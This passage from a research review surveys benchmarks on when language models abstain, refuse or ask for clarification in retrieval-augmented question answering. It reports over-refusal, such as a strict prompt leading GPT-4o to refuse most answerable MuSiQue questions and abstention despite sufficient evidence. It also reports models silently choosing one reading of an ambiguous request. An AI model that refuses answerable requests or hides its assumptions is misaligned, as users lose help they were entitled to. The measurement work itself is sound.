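*DeclineCraft* (2026) tested 20 open models from many families with retrieved passages and found no significant correlation between correct abstention and either total parameters (−0.24) or the parameters in use at any one time (+0.21). Newer models did no better. With only 20 models, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.45 to be significant, so these results don't rule out a moderate effect.

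Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a model abstains when the passages are not enough. In *The RAT* (2026), the language models Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 abstained far more often when the search had failed than when it had succeeded, while the abstention rate of a third model, Apertus, differed much less between the two cases. Models that differ in this way could still have similar accuracy on the task.

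### Underspecified requests in UAEval4RAG

*Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) introduces UAEval4RAG, a tool that generates unanswerable requests for any collection of documents. One of its six categories is underspecified requests, which lack information needed for a proper response. For example, "Is a pet allowed?" doesn't name a place, and "Who was the Prime Minister in 1956?" doesn't name a country. Another category is requests that fit the documents' subject but have no answer in them.

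The written criteria allow a model to respond to an underspecified request by refusing, asking for clarification or giving a balanced answer that covers several perspectives. The judge model's instructions are stricter, leaving out refusal and giving "I don't know" as an example of an unacceptable response to the question about the Prime Minister, because the answering model should have asked for clarification.

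The table shows the share of acceptable responses for two collections of Wikipedia text.

| Model | Underspecified, TriviaQA | Underspecified, MuSiQue | No answer in documents, TriviaQA | No answer in documents, MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 45% | 81% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30% | 70% | 95% | 97% |
| Gemini Pro | 34% | 50% | 77% | 79% |

Every model handled missing answers much better than underspecified requests. Some of the gap may come from the judge, which accepts a plain refusal when the documents lack an answer but apparently not when the request is underspecified. The rest of the gap suggests that noticing several possible meanings is a different skill from noticing that an answer is missing. None of the three companies has published its model's size, so the table can't show whether size helps.

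Prompting GPT-4o with instructions about when to reject a request raised its rate of acceptable responses across all six categories from 53.2% to 84.3% on TriviaQA, with no loss of accuracy on answerable questions. On MuSiQue, the rate rose from 61.7% to 85.8%, but accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. A stricter prompt cut MuSiQue accuracy to 16%, because the model refused most of the questions it could have answered.

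Excessive refusal can also depend on the language of the question. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4's rate of abstaining despite sufficient evidence was 0.37 on English questions and 0.15 on Japanese ones.

### Guessing from memory

One test of whether models know when to decline gives them no passages at all. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that tests what models know and whether they recognize the gaps in their knowledge. Their employer, the testing firm Artificial Analysis, publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model:

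hallucination rate = wrong answers / (all questions − correct answers)

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20, its rate is 20/40, or 50%.

When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one.

A small model can have a low rate. In a ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that knows very little can achieve this by declining to answer almost every question. The most accurate model in the ranking, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly but did not have one of the three lowest rates.

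These rates are weak evidence of how the same models would treat a passage. A model that guesses freely from memory might still recognize that a list of printers doesn't explain what HP is. Another might decline to guess without a passage but become overconfident when given one, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did in the tests by Joren and colleagues.

### Why size seemed to help on ASQA

One possible explanation for these differing results is that larger models are better at judging whether a single passage contains an answer, but show this only when the prompt invites them to decline. VerDICT provides a single passage and such a prompt. Many other tests provide a lot of text, or none, and do not invite the model to decline, so it answers by default.

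The best support comes from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which appear in two of the benchmarks. In the main AbstentionBench results, where the prompts don't encourage abstention, the two models abstained about equally often. In RefusalBench, where the prompt includes one passage and a list of refusal codes, the 70B model made about three times as many correct refusals as the 8B model. This fits the explanation, but the two benchmarks also differ in their questions and scoring.

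Separate evidence suggests that instructing models to abstain affects whether they do. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) gave three OpenAI models 100 questions without the context needed to answer them. Without an instruction to abstain, all three answered every question. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained every time, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on only 62 questions. The difference between weaker and stronger models therefore appeared only with the instruction. But GPT-4o mini did as well as GPT-4o, and noticing that there is no context at all is much easier than noticing a gap in a relevant passage.

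The evidence that extra passages lower refusal accuracy is weaker. Claude 4 Sonnet's refusal accuracy fell from 73.0% with one passage to 36.1% with ten, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 62.3% to 47.4%. But the ten-passage version of RefusalBench has different and more complex questions, so the extra passages may not be the main cause. The size comparisons come from the single-passage version, so they don't show whether Llama 3.1 70B would keep its lead with ten passages.

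Even a single passage can mislead a small model if it contains part of the answer. *CLADE* (2026) compared pages that don't mention the requested fact with pages that give only the broader family the answer belongs to. With this partial information, the abstention rate fell from 83.8% to 55.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B, from 45.0% to 18.1% for OLMo 2, and from 75.0% to 43.3% for Granite. Some of the drop came from the harder questions that went with the partial pages. Adjusting for this reduced the drop to about 14 points across the three models, and to almost zero for Qwen.

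Such partial information may explain why Llama 3.1 8B did so badly with VerDICT, whose search favours pages that look relevant. The *CLADE* figures are for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether larger models handle partial information better.

The consequences of declining may also affect how often models decline. When VerDICT's model returns "null", the system can still use 19 other passages. In most of the other tests, declining leaves the user without an answer, which may make models trained to be helpful less likely to decline. None of these studies varied the consequences of declining while keeping the passages the same.

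A direct test would give Llama 3.1 8B and 70B the same ASQA questions with either one passage or 20 at a time, and with or without the option to return "null". Lee and colleagues kept that option in every VerDICT run, and their comparison with RAC changed the instructions along with the number of passages. If the explanation is right, the gap between the two models should be widest with one passage and the option to return "null". If the gap is the same in all four conditions, that would instead suggest something about ASQA, such as the larger model's greater familiarity with Wikipedia.

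## Interpretations from memory in 2026 models: invalid readings and missed ones

A model that works without passages has nothing to ground its interpretations in. It can still propose an invalid reading, meaning one with a false answer, or miss a reading whose answer it knows. Several studies from 2026 measure these errors, some of them using much newer models than those tested on ASQA. Stronger models proposed fewer invalid readings but still missed many readings they could have answered.

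### The answers a question admits and the answers a model knows

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) discusses the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" Sterling Holloway did in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film. Both answers are valid no matter who is answering, but a particular model may have learned both, one or neither, depending on its size and training.

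Tang and colleagues argue that a model's response should depend on which answers it can give. A model that can name both actors should ask which film the user means. A model that can name only one should answer, because it has no alternative to offer, and a model that can name neither should abstain. But under this rule, a model that can identify the 2016 film but not its cast would name Sterling Holloway without mentioning the other film. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't count readings that a model recognizes but can't answer.

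Each model was asked each of the human-written interpretations from AmbigQA ten times, and an answer counted as known if the model gave it at least nine times. Stronger models knew more answers, but even the strongest knew substantially fewer than the annotators had found. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, GPT-4.1 without passages correctly answered every annotated interpretation for 21.4% of ambiguous questions, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 3.3%.

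### The CircleClar check

A model asked for every possible answer may also list wrong ones. For example, when asked who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book, a model might name Sterling Holloway (1967), Scarlett Johansson (2016) and Bill Murray, who was in the 2016 film but voiced the bear. Tang and colleagues built CircleClar to remove such wrong answers using only the model itself.

1. The model lists all the answers it can think of, six times over, and the system pools the lists.
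2. For each answer, the model writes the interpretation that would make it right. For Holloway, this might be "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film The Jungle Book?"
3. The model answers that interpretation ten times, without seeing the original question or the proposed answer.
4. The system keeps the proposed answer if it is the most common result and comes back at least six times out of ten.

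The last step uses this score for a proposed answer *y*:

recovery(y) = (1/R) · Σ 1[zᵣ = y], summed over r = 1, …, R

R is the number of fresh attempts, here ten, and zᵣ is the answer on attempt *r*. The bracket is 1 if the two answers mean the same thing and 0 otherwise. For Murray, the model might write "Who voiced the snake in the 2016 film?" and then answer "Scarlett Johansson" every time, so Murray would score 0 and the system would drop him.

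The check tests only whether answers are consistent. If a model repeatedly names Murray as the voice of the snake, that wrong answer will pass. The check could also miss the error if the model wrote a question about the bear instead of the snake, since Murray would be the correct answer to that question.

### Fewer invalid readings from stronger models

Tang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B-A3B, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 on 1,000 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA and on a curated set of 100, most of which also came from AmbigQA. For the curated set, they rejected questions such as "What is the latest version of iPhone software?", for which AmbigQA's annotators had created extra readings by adding years the user never mentioned. They also added missing readings and corrected factual errors.

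When the models listed their answers once, without the check, their F1 scores on the curated set were 23.4, 41.4, 59.4 and 68.5, in the order above. These scores, like the precision and recall in the table, measure a model's list against the answers in that model's memory. The table covers the 1,000 questions.

| Model | Precision, one list | Precision, CircleClar | Gain in points | Recall, one list |
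|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.6% | 49.5% | 33.9 | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.5% | 48.4% | 25.8 | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 37.1% | 50.7% | 13.6 | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9% | 58.2% | 3.3 | 61.1% |

The gain from CircleClar shrinks with each stronger model. On the curated set, it fell from 33 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B to 22 for GPT-5.4-mini and 2 for GPT-5.5. CircleClar starts from six lists rather than one, so these gains don't measure the effect of its check alone. But Tang and colleagues found the same trend when they compared the pooled lists before and after the check.

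They infer that larger models propose fewer invalid answers. The check can only remove answers, so it can raise precision only if some of them are wrong. Suppose it catches three-quarters of the wrong answers and keeps all the right ones. Precision would then rise from 33% to 67% for a list with two right and four wrong answers, but on average only from 86% to 96% for a list with six right and one wrong.

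The gain may also shrink partly because stronger models repeat the same false answer more consistently, which makes their errors harder to catch. This can't fully explain the change, because the stronger models already had much higher precision before any check. Results on 100 unambiguous questions support this conclusion. GPT-5.5's single list exactly matched its knowledge on 84 of them, compared with 40 to 59 for the other three models.

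However, the scoring probably exaggerates the difference. If a model can't reliably give any of the answers to a question, anything it lists counts as invalid, even a correct answer that it gives some of the time. This happens most often with small models. CircleClar can get full marks in such cases by returning an empty list, so part of its large gain for Qwen3-4B comes from abstaining. The comparison also includes only two known model sizes, 4 and 30 billion parameters, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the sizes of its two models.

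In this experiment, a reading is invalid if its answer is wrong, whether or not a passage supports it. "Harry Potter" would easily pass CircleClar as an interpretation of "What is HP?", because a model can write a question about the novels and answer it the same way ten times, but it would be ungrounded in a company's files. "Horizon Project" would fail, or never come up, even if those files explained it in detail. The drop in invalid readings is therefore compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding on ASQA that about half of the interpretations written without passages were ungrounded, whichever model wrote them.

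### Known answers that models leave out

While precision rises, recall falls from 85.0% for Qwen3-4B to 61.1% for GPT-5.5. Recall is measured against the answers a model has in memory, so a model with none for a question automatically gets 100% on it. GPT-5.5 has more answers in memory and therefore more to leave out, so its lower recall doesn't mean that it found fewer answers.

Still, on the curated set, one list from GPT-5.5 covered only 68.6% of the answers the model could have given. A rival method called ICE, which has the model write interpretations and then answer each several times, covered 84.8% with similar precision. Pooling more lists before the check also helped the two OpenAI models on this set but hurt the two Qwen models. Tang and colleagues suggest that the main problem is invalid answers for small models and missed answers for larger ones.

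A model may also leave out readings because it doesn't check whether the question is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie gave ten models 575 ambiguous and 425 clear questions from AmbigQA. In one test, the models classified each question as ambiguous or clear. In another, they answered it, and a judge model noted whether they asked for clarification. The table gives results for six of the models when they were given no passages.

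| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clear questions called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which it asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% |

Most models flagged a majority of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but almost never raised the ambiguity when asked to answer. Su and Cardie blame training that rewards answers people find helpful. The models' instructions to answer the question directly also contributed.

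The models' ability to recognize ambiguity is also weaker than the first column suggests. Qwen 2.5 14B called clear questions ambiguous almost as often as ambiguous ones, so its judgments carried little information. For GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap between the two rates was about 24 points. Stronger models generally did better, though Qwen 14B did slightly worse than Qwen 7B.

Models asked clarifying questions even less often when given retrieved passages. On ambiguous questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%. Passages also widened the average accuracy gap between clear and ambiguous questions from about 8 points to about 13. The gap grew for eight of the ten models, and most for weak ones. Without passages, Qwen 2.5 14B was 4 points more accurate on ambiguous questions than on clear ones, but with passages it was 10 points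 less accurate. For GPT-4.1, the gap narrowed slightly, from 15.5 to 14.1 points. The gap probably widened overall because passages can supply facts a model lacks, but not what the user meant.

Su and Cardie conclude that models treat the presence of passages mainly as a sign that a question is answerable, because six of the ten flagged fewer ambiguous questions when given passages. But in their results, passages also helped nine of the ten models distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones, widening the gap between how often they flagged each. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the gap grew from 1.5 points to 16.7. The models seem to use information from the passages when asked to judge whether a question is ambiguous, but not when asked to answer it.

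Newer models also commit to one reading. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), models talked to a simulated user who had one interpretation of an AmbigQA question in mind and corrected any wrong assumption. The models got no hint that the question was ambiguous. Microsoft's small model Phi-4 averaged 1.13 wrong assumptions per conversation, compared with 1.07 for a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1, 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.81 for GPT-5.4.

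GPT-5.4 completed 31.8% of the conversations without a wrong assumption or a needless question. The test covers all 3,649 interpretations of its 1,142 questions, so a model that always gave one valid reading and never mentioned another would match the user about 31% of the time. The strongest models scored almost exactly that, so they may know more of the facts without being better at noticing that the user could mean something else.

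Telling GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected ambiguity cut its wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But the average conversation grew from 1.9 to 4.2 turns, and the number of times the model repeated a question it had already settled rose from 0.12 to 1.83.

### Interpretations that models can compute but don't report

A missed interpretation can mean that a model couldn't work out the answer, or that it could and didn't say so. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) separates these two cases in a task where a model turns a request into SQL, a database query language. The model sees how the database is organized, so a failed search can't explain a missing interpretation.

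One of the requests asks for the average rental price per day of a group of films. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another $6 for six days. Averaging the two daily prices, $3 and $1, gives $2.00. Dividing the average price by the average rental period gives $1.50. Both are reasonable readings, and a user who sees only one figure can't tell which calculation produced it.

For each such choice, Xu and colleagues wrote three otherwise identical requests, making 204 sets. Two requests each asked for a specific calculation, and the third left the choice open. The prompt explicitly invited the model to state its assumptions and add queries for other readings. If a model gets both specific requests right but returns only one calculation for the open request, it has failed to report a reading it could compute.

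Xu and colleagues tested two models from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) and two from OpenAI (GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna). The models answered 80–98% of the specific requests correctly. When a model got both specific requests in a set right, it returned both readings of the open request in 58% of cases for Sonnet, 48% for Sol, 31% for Haiku and 15% for Luna. The stronger model returned both about twice as often as the weaker one for Anthropic and about three times as often for OpenAI, but even the stronger models often left out a reading they could compute.

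The gap was smaller on Ambrosia, the database benchmark by Saparina and Lapata. The models could compute 49–66% of the interpretations they had left out there, compared with 72–94% on the new request sets, so about a third to a half of the misses on Ambrosia were failures to compute. Even when a model could answer every specific version of a question, it gave all the interpretations of the ambiguous version only 12–28% of the time.

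The models rarely made the opposite mistake of describing a choice as open when the request was specific. Each did so at most once in 204 responses. The older models that called most clear questions ambiguous made this kind of mistake far more often, but they had been told to look for ambiguity and were judging questions rather than writing queries.

Xu and colleagues got more complete answers by having a model first list the readings of a request, if there was more than one, and then answer each in a separate call. On 111 of their own open requests, Sonnet returned every reading 58% of the time with a single prompt that asked for all of them and 70% with the separate steps, while Sol improved from 42% to 56%. On 90 ambiguous questions from Ambrosia, Sonnet improved from 29% to 36% and Sol from 20% to 41%. Precision on clear requests rose in all four comparisons. Xu and colleagues suggest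 that training may help more than scale, since the models can already do most of the computing. This fits the earlier result that a trained 4B model covered more readings than an untrained 235B one.

### Why many possible continuations may be hard for smaller models

Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, offer a theoretical reason why small models might struggle when a question has many answers. A language model writes one token at a time, each time assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "the cat sat on the", several words are plausible. Zucchet and colleagues call such a point ambiguous, a much broader sense of the word than in "ambiguous question". The more plausible continuations there are, the harder it is for a model to learn the right probabilities.

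Part of the reason is storage. Their analysis covers the last layer of the network, which turns a vector summarizing the text so far into probabilities:

number of contexts the layer can store ∝ h · d / k

Here *h* is the length of the vector, *d* is the size of the vocabulary and *k* is the number of equally likely next tokens. Storing four continuations is like storing four separate facts, so the layer can store only a quarter as many such contexts. A smaller model has less room, so it would run out sooner.

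Learning also takes longer when a context has more possible continuations. If their number, *k*, is small compared with the vocabulary, the error late in training is roughly proportional to *k* / *t*, where *t* is training time. A context with five continuations therefore needs about five times as much training as a context with one to reach the same error. Each training text also shows only one of the possible continuations, which adds noise.

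The analysis also shows that the vector must have at least 2*k* numbers to represent every possible set of *k* continuations exactly. This limit is unlikely to matter for a question with a few readings. The vectors in OLMo-2 13B, one of the models in the study, have 5,120 numbers, enough for 2,560 continuations under ideal conditions.

Zucchet and colleagues trained a 4-million-parameter model on text generated from known probabilities, so they could measure its errors exactly. Among contexts that appeared equally often in training, the model did worse on those with more continuations. It consistently gave some probability to words that could not come next. If the same thing happens when a model lists the answers to a question, some of that misplaced probability would produce invalid readings, like those CircleClar removes from small models' lists, though neither study tests this link.

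Ambiguous words alone don't seem to cause the problem. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, trained small models on recipes and children's stories in which they had merged pairs of unrelated words. "Marmalade" and "structure", for example, both became "structalade". Overall next-token accuracy rose when they replaced every occurrence of both words, probably because the smaller vocabulary left the model fewer options to choose from, and did not change significantly when they replaced half. However, accuracy fell on the passages that contained the ambiguous words.

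Evidence from larger models only partly supports the idea that size matters most where many continuations are possible. Zucchet and colleagues compared OLMo-2 1B with the 13B version, which stood in for the true probabilities, and again found larger errors where more continuations were possible. But when they replaced the 1B model with a 7B one, the biggest improvements came in common contexts with few continuations. In the experiment with generated text, adding parameters helped about equally whether there were few continuations or many. The theory therefore gives a good reason why questions with many answers are hard for any model and why a small model can master fewer of them, but it doesn't establish that small models fall further behind on these questions than on others.
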